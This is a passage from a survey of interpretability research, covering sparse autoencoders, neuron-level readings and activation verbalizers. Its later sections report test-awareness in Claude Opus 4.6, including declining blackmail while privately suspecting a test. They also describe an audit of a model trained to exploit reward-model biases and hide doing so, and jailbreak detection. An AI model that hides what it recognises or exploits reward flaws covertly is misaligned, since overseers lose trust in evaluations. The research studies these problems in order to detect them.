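The error in an SAE's reconstruction of an activation is sometimes called dark matter. O'Neill and colleagues test how much of this error has a simple structure by fitting a linear map that predicts it from the activation. If the map predicts the error well, the dictionary has probably missed some ordinary linear features. Any error the map can't predict may involve more complicated structure, such as the curves in activation space described earlier. Previous work had found that a linear map could predict much of the error.

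Instead of enlarging the dictionary, researchers can train an SAE on a narrower subject. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text, and these explained 15 to 20 percentage points more of the variance in activations on medical text than general SAEs did.

An SAE can explain more variance without finding the right features, as in the example where v₃ stood in for v₁ and v₂. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested this on artificial activations built from known features. Three of four leading types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

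### The same data, different features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, but researchers can check whether two SAE training runs find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between the two features' directions was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two random directions in spaces this large would have a cosine similarity close to zero.

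Only 30% of the features were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 features for a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in a smaller dictionary for the much smaller Pythia-160M. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its counterpart in the other dictionary was almost unrelated (cosine 0.10). A single SAE therefore misses features that another run would have found. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, so enlarging the dictionary did not bring the runs closer to one complete list.

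Gerasimov and colleagues examined the instability more closely by training 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares types of SAE with similar numbers of active features.

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
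|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The types of sparse autoencoder that reconstructed the activations best were also the least stable. Longer training improved stability at first, but about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features were less important. They were active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one, but removing the stable ones still had a much larger effect on both reconstruction and next-token prediction. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions.

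Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features are often different descriptions of the same region of activation space. If several features lie in one plane, an SAE may find the plane, but many different sets of directions can describe it. They tested this on artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a direction they learned for the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. In GPT-2, the space spanned by one run's unstable features also closely matched the space spanned by another's.

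That match is less specific than it sounds, because the shared space in GPT-2 has an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, by the researchers' measure. They also don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable features, those that recur across runs, takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim and Dasari, 2026) reports that six simple statistics from a single TopK run can predict which features are stable. The best predictor was how many other features point in similar directions, and features with more such neighbors were more likely to recur.

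### A few enormous activations

SAE reconstruction scores and rankings of important features can be badly wrong when a few activations are much larger than the rest. Many language models produce such massive activations at a few tokens, often the first in the text. Attention heads seem to attend to these tokens when nothing else is relevant. Massive activations have a large effect on SAEs because they can cause most of the variance in a layer's activations to lie along one direction.

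Suppose one direction holds 99% of the variance, and an SAE rebuilds it perfectly but captures nothing else. Its reported error is only 1%. In general, if the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost exactly, then

error on everything else ≈ reported error / (1 − w).

Delisle and Tan found that this formula was accurate to within 0.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The reported score made that error look about 890 times smaller than it was.

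The dominant direction also affects which features the SAE learns. Suppose this direction is the first axis and the activation is (10, 0). One feature pointing along (1, 0) can reconstruct it with strength 10. Two features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 8.33, can also reconstruct it because their second entries cancel. TopK does not favor the first solution, so each run can learn a different group of partly aligned features. If a researcher then removes one of the pair, the reconstruction becomes (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67), with a large second entry that the original activation lacks. This error worsens the model's predictions, which makes the removed feature look important.

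Researchers often choose which features to study by how much damage removing them does. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Delisle and Tan also tested whether the lost cancellation explained the damage. In four models, removing only the part of a feature outside the dominant direction did 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

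To test the cause, they added a penalty on feature strengths to the TopK loss. In the example, the total strength is 16.7 with two features and 10 with one, so the penalty favours the single feature. On GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 features rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

The proposed remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised sharing among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error on the remaining content by about a third in Qwen2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models. For an existing SAE, excluding from the ranking any features that partly align with the dominant direction worked about as well, without retraining.

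The remedy doesn't solve the general problem of instability, since sharing across whole dictionaries remained between 44 and 68%. The ratio of error outside the dominant direction to reported error also varies between released dictionaries. It was about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 but close to 1 for the original Gemma Scope. For the Qwen collection, it was about 99 on ordinary text and fell to about 1.03 once the researchers excluded the extreme activations, as the collection's developers had done in training.

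### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

An SAE could have all these faults and still be good enough for practical work. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this by trying to detect prompts in which a user asks a Gemma 2 model for help with something harmful. These included prompts with jailbreaks, additions meant to get around a model's safety training. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to count the words in it. The hardest test used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the detectors' training data.

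Linear probes on the whole activation were nearly perfect on this test, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. Classifiers with about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected SAE features to do well, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than a linear probe.

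A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activation. The SAE had therefore discarded some of the information that identifies harmful intent, so choosing better features from the same dictionary could not have solved the whole problem.

SAE features did help the team find flaws in its own data, such as prompts from one source that tended to end in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could identify accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

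SAEs have also lagged in steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark that tests how well different methods make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Steering with a direction found by subtracting average activations scored 84.5, while the equivalent method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference.

The DeepMind team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. It cited the failures on practical tasks, absorption, missing features and noisy weak activations, and speculated that the field had invested too much in the method. It still expected SAEs to remain helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

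### Whether a dictionary has to be the true one

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the harmful-intent test didn't really measure how well SAEs decompose activations. Even a perfect dictionary might not beat a linear probe, because a researcher with good labels can fit the probe directly to the category of interest. The model may not represent "harmful intent", as a dataset defines it, as a single concept. A member of the DeepMind team answered that losing narrowly to the probe would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The information lost in the SAEs' reconstructions supports that answer, although it doesn't show how well a complete dictionary would have done.

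Marks also thinks interpretability doesn't have to be exhaustive to be valuable. He is content to treat an SAE as an elaborate way of clustering activations, with some connection to the model's mechanisms. On this view, two different dictionaries can both be useful. Paulo and Belrose reach a similar conclusion from their own results, calling the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a universal list of what the model uses. Proving a model safe by listing all its features would require much more than a useful decomposition.

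An imperfect dictionary is most useful when labelled data is hard to get. Marks and his colleagues had a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies but relied partly on gender. They looked through the SAE features it used, judged which ones concerned gender and removed them. This required no examples labelled by gender, which a linear probe for gender would have needed. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. That made him less confident that the approach would work on a more complicated task of the same kind, although he thinks the argument for trying it still holds.

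## Whether single neurons can be read directly

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because a model's individual neurons have seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to be interpretable. If neurons can be read directly, researchers can avoid many of the problems with SAEs, because reading neurons requires no second network, leaves no reconstruction error and doesn't depend on the random seed of a later training run. Several groups argued in 2025 and 2026 that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

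### What one neuron does

In most recent open models, including Qwen2.5-7B, each neuron has three fixed vectors. Two of them read from the residual stream and the third writes to it. If x is the rescaled residual stream at some token, the neuron computes a single number,

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and adds a × d to the stream. The vector g works as a gate. When g·x is well above zero, SiLU hardly changes it, and u·x determines whether the neuron's activation is positive or negative. When g·x is well below zero, SiLU returns a number close to zero, and the neuron adds very little.

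| Gate reading, g·x | Second reading, u·x | Activation, a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

A positive activation adds some amount of d, and a negative one adds some amount of −d. These two poles of the neuron can serve different functions. Training fixes d, so only the amount varies from token to token. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". A researcher who steers a model also adds some amount of a fixed vector, but chooses the amount by hand.

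A single neuron is more likely to have a meaning than a single coordinate of the residual stream, because the gate acts on each neuron separately. Training may therefore lead a single neuron to encode something useful, though not necessarily something people have a name for.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests. When this neuron fires strongly, we can't tell from its activation alone which of the four is present.

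The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things was superposition. If a network combines features because they rarely occur together, regardless of their meaning, then we can infer little from one thing a neuron responds to about what else it responds to.

Early attempts to describe neurons automatically also went badly. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 and then predict their activations from the descriptions. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons but reported that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the project, writes in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

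*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same GPT-4 descriptions of neurons in two ways. It checked whether each neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the described concept and on no others, and whether intervening on the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even the descriptions to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

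### Small circuits made of neurons

Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, reopened the question in November 2025 by comparing neurons with SAE features as parts of circuits. One of the tasks that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used was verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones as the circuit and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. They then calculated

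faithfulness = (C − E) / (M − E),

where M is the whole model's preference for the correct verb, C is the preference with only the circuit intact, and E is the preference with everything replaced by averages. If M is 4, C is 3.8 and E is 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, replacing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. The same ratio should then be close to zero, because otherwise the model can do the task without the circuit.

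About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both measures, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because the comparisons used the feed-forward layer's output, in which the last matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect removed the remaining gap.

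Arora and colleagues also studied state-capital questions like the one about Dallas that Lindsey and colleagues had used. They found small sets of neurons that mapped a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer. But verb agreement and recalling state capitals are simple tasks with known correct answers, so the results don't show that a few hundred neurons could explain why a model deceives a user or how it plans a long program. A small circuit can also contain neurons nobody knows how to describe.

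### The argument that researchers misread the mixing

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability technology. He argues that neurons looked jumbled mostly because of poorly designed networks and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he trained versions with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. He did not see the smaller networks save space by combining unrelated things, which is the behavior superposition would predict.

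Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to be superposition, with the network storing the car feature in a combination of neurons that later neurons could decode. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

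His main evidence about language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many of these also have related minor uses. About 7% do two related things, and he doesn't yet understand the last 2 to 4%. Because he counts poles, a neuron with one clear job at each pole would count as two successes even if the jobs were unrelated.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from its old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

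Superposition could also produce a neuron that responds to both, but the combination would be arbitrary. If Cammarata is right, copies of the model saved during training should show the intermediate step that connects the two concepts. He reports seeing this pattern wherever he has looked. But a chain of two or three associations can connect almost any pair of concepts, so this test is convincing only if researchers decide in advance what counts as a connection.

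Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on similar judgements about how weak an activation can be and still count, and how much a single job can include. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the Titanic and more weakly on topics including other voyages and steam engines. He considers these topics related, but another rater might count three jobs. When he examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He treats these percentages as rough guides and is wary of applying one threshold to every neuron, which makes his estimate harder for others to reproduce.

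Goodfire benefits commercially if customers believe that neural networks are readable. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had considered buying the company. Anthropic, which has published similar findings through its Fellows Program, backs Goodfire. These interests make replication by other groups more valuable, though they don't make the results wrong.

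### Goodfire's tests on one model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, measured several of these properties in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward layers contain many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at once. In each layer and for each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's average error in predicting the next token rose by 2.9%. A person reading the neurons could therefore ignore the weaker activations on typical text without losing much of what the model uses, although the error may be much larger on a few unusual tokens.

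Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important activations serve only a few functions.

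AI agents also ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each one. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- **Simulation.** Switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. Replacing its strong activations with values predicted from the description repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
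- **Writing new text.** A language model used the description to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest because random texts contain few near misses. The simulation test is harder because the predictions must be good enough for the rest of the model to use. Writing new text shows that a description applies beyond the examples the agents saw, but it can't rule out that the neuron also responds to something the description omits.

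A capable agent might also find a plausible description for almost anything. Descriptions of SAE features can score highly even when the underlying model has random weights. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. A random direction mixes many neurons in arbitrary amounts, so if neurons are natural units, they should have fewer and clearer functions than such mixtures. If neurons and random directions looked alike, the clear functions found for neurons would come from the method rather than from the neurons.

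### The same test on more models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, the group fixed the allowed rise in error at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token.

In all four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person could not practically read that many activations one at a time, even with a perfect description of every neuron.

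The group also found that Goodfire's count left out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues had left this expert untouched. With it included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in error.

Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router. If it sends an expert only certain kinds of token, the neurons in that expert will look selective because they receive no other kinds. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

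Results could also depend on the text used to test a neuron. A description could fit a neuron on ordinary web pages but miss what it does during a jailbreak. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and suggests testing nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, because interpretability is most useful for behaviour that nobody expected.

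### What a neuron adds

Most early studies described neurons by the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons write to the residual stream, using the J-lens to turn each neuron's output vector into words.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, but an automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention "John". The sign of the activation also matters. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the negative of its output vector.

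Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is narrower than Cammarata's estimate because it concerns what a neuron adds in a particular case, and the same neuron could still have unrelated uses in other contexts. The J-lens also doesn't work as well for concepts without their own token, so it could miss a second contribution. And we can know that a neuron adds "John" without knowing which John the model is representing.

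Researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which would make it easier to compare neurons from different layers. Facts were more spread out across neurons, and researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a single fact wrong. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, so parts of it could be read from individual neurons even though no single neuron stored the whole fact.

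The second part of the study applied neurons to safety work. Neurons selected without any training detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, seemed to hide it instead.

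### From neurons to a whole activation

Even a perfect description of every neuron would not be enough to translate an activation in the residual stream. By the end of layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, about 265,000 neurons could have added to the 3,584 numbers in each token's activation. Someone with access to the whole run can record what each neuron added, but the activation alone contains only the total, and different combinations of neurons can produce the same total.

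The total also includes everything attention has added. Attention heads in the first two layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku built the curve that represents the number of characters in a line, and a list of active neurons would not show how they did it. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that feed-forward layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need other methods for the residual stream and attention.

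MLP neurons could be free of superposition even if the residual stream is not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this in well-trained models that use most of their capacity. Her reasons include that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, evidence that neurons are readable is not evidence against superposition in the residual stream, and methods such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might still be needed there.

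The connections between neurons are also hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even perfectly understood features have to pass information through the narrow residual stream. Two features can therefore be strongly connected in the model's weights even if they are never active together. A researcher reading the weights as a wiring diagram could mistake such a connection for part of a real computation.

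### What would decide the dispute

Researchers outside Goodfire could test the 90% estimate by labelling a random sample of neurons under rules set in advance, including how weak an activation can be and still count, and how broadly a neuron's function can be defined. The raters should not know whether they are labelling a neuron, an SAE feature or a random direction. The test passages should include near misses and unusual texts such as jailbreaks. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the estimate. Researchers could test recursive generalization by choosing neurons that respond to two seemingly unrelated things, predicting the link between them, and then looking for that link in saved copies of the model from earlier in training.

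These tests would settle whether most neurons have a function that can be described, but not whether the descriptions explain what a model does. testingthewaters proposes that an interpretation should be more informative than the prompt alone. Suppose one group predicts how a model will behave in a new situation from only the prompt, and another group also sees descriptions of the active neurons. If the second group does much better on complex behaviour such as deception, neurons are useful units even if some have several functions. If it does no better, finding that a high share of neurons have one function would matter much less.

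## Translating activations into sentences

Probes, lenses, sparse autoencoders and neuron descriptions all explain an activation with items from a fixed list. A verbalizer is a language model that takes in an activation and describes it in ordinary sentences. Sentences can express phrases and relations between concepts, which a ranked list of words, such as the J-lens readout, leaves out. But a verbalizer can write a fluent description that is false.

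### Putting an activation into another prompt

In *Patchscopes* (2024), an early method that needed no training, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues had a model explain its own activations by inserting them into a different prompt. To read the activation for "CEO", they ran the model on a text containing the word and saved the activation. They then gave the model a prompt in which several words each appeared twice, followed by a question mark, and replaced the activation at the question mark with the saved one. The repetition makes the model likely to write out whatever the activation stands for.

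Researchers can also use other prompts, such as "Tell me facts about X". Given the activation at the last token of "Alexander the Great" from each successive layer, the model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. On twelve tasks about facts and common sense, the method clearly beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five.

However, the model keeps computing after the patch. If a researcher patches the activation for "Italy" into "The capital of X is" and gets "Rome", the original activation may have encoded only Italy, and the later layers may have retrieved the capital. Still, the new prompt doesn't include the original text, so any information from that text must come through the patched activation.

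### Training a model to answer questions

A model also isn't trained to read activations inserted where they don't normally occur. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) addressed this by fine-tuning a copy of the model to answer questions about activations. They put an instruction, such as one to adopt a certain personality, before a piece of text and recorded activations from that text. GPT wrote questions and answers about the instruction, and the copy learned to give those answers from the activations. Barez and colleagues warn that what the copy learns may not carry over to other kinds of activation.

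Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, therefore trained on a wider range of tasks, with about a million examples. They kept the questions about instructions and added yes/no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. They also had the model predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations, which requires no labels. The oracle receives an activation v at a placeholder token, where the researchers add it to the residual stream h after scaling it to the same length:

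h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

One test used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task where a model followed secret instructions decoded from its prompt, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. The oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models.

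Researchers can only train an oracle on questions whose answers they know. A question can also suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the oracle can make a plausible guess without using the activation.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for both questions and known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder, but compresses the activation into a short English text instead of a list of feature strengths. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

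The verbalizer V receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and writes a text z. The reconstructor R sees only z. It is cut off after the layer that h came from, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into a guess at h. Training reduces

average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description that V writes for h.

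All activations are scaled to length 1, so the error depends only on the angle between the original and the guess. If two descriptions of the same activation lead to guesses with cosine similarities to the original of 0.8 and 0.6, the squared errors are 0.4 and 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. For open models, the researchers sampled several descriptions of each activation and trained the verbalizer to write the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors more often. In the example, it would become more likely to write the first description.

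This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and early runs sometimes produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They fine-tuned both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses, then added a penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the verbalizer's wording close to that style.

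The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures reconstruction quality. It is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect match. FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so the descriptions probably did not pass information between the two models mainly through hidden codes.

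### A description of a planned rhyme

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", ending the second line with "a starving rabbit". The researchers read the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The description of this activation began with "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern" and included possible endings such as "He was a hungry rabbit". It also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

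The researchers tested whether the rabbit mattered by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description therefore contained something connected to the plan, along with invented details.

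The researchers also tested the descriptions on information they knew the activation should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation. Performance improved during training for all three Claude models they tried, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of classification questions, Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%. Anyone who read the original text could probably answer all these questions, so the tests show that the descriptions became more informative but not that they are better than other methods.

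### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to check whether the model had unspoken suspicions that it was being tested. Recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour, as in the J-lens blackmail experiment. In a similar scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to attempt blackmail and mentioned no suspicion, but an NLA description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

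For each transcript, the researchers read descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in the model's responses and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description referred to a test. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples. More than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports test awareness of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on a standard coding benchmark. Test awareness was below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

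These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers read, so they are more useful for comparing situations than for estimating how often the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the measure responded as expected. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

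Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But they argue that this state could represent artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark, since a state representing either would respond to the same changes. The steering result counts somewhat against this, because the steering direction came from a prompt that told the model it was being tested. But the result doesn't show whether the model believes it is being tested or only represents the idea of a test.

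In another part of the audit, the researchers could check what the descriptions suggested against the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

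### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an auditing test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to have a secret motive. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws.

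Agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. The NLA mainly helped them connect the odd behaviours to a common cause and didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. The choice of layer also mattered. Verbalizers for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

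The verbalizer in this test had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the invented study and could have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that verbalizers can draw on their own knowledge in this way. The source of the clue may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know what a particular activation contains.

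### Details that the verbalizer makes up

Most of the specific claims in these descriptions have no support in the text the model was reading. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split descriptions into single claims and used a language model to compare each one with the source text. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

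A claim that the prompt doesn't support can still be right about the activation. The prompt didn't mention the rabbit in the couplet, for example, but the model was planning to write it. This explanation is much less plausible for three conflicting versions of someone's name.

Lek and colleagues then trained new NLAs on three open models to see how the problem develops. As reconstruction improved, an index combining unsupported claims with writing defects rose, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. The descriptions also became more informative, for instance by better separating pairs of texts like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", which share a topic and nearly all their words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a high but roughly constant rate of false claims during training on Claude models, so the increase may not occur in every model.

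Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, found an even larger gap between how well an NLA reconstructs activations and how truthful its claims are. They trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B using deliberately false guesses from Claude in the first stage. The finished NLA made claims that were 99.3% implausible, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that started from honest guesses. In the honestly trained NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

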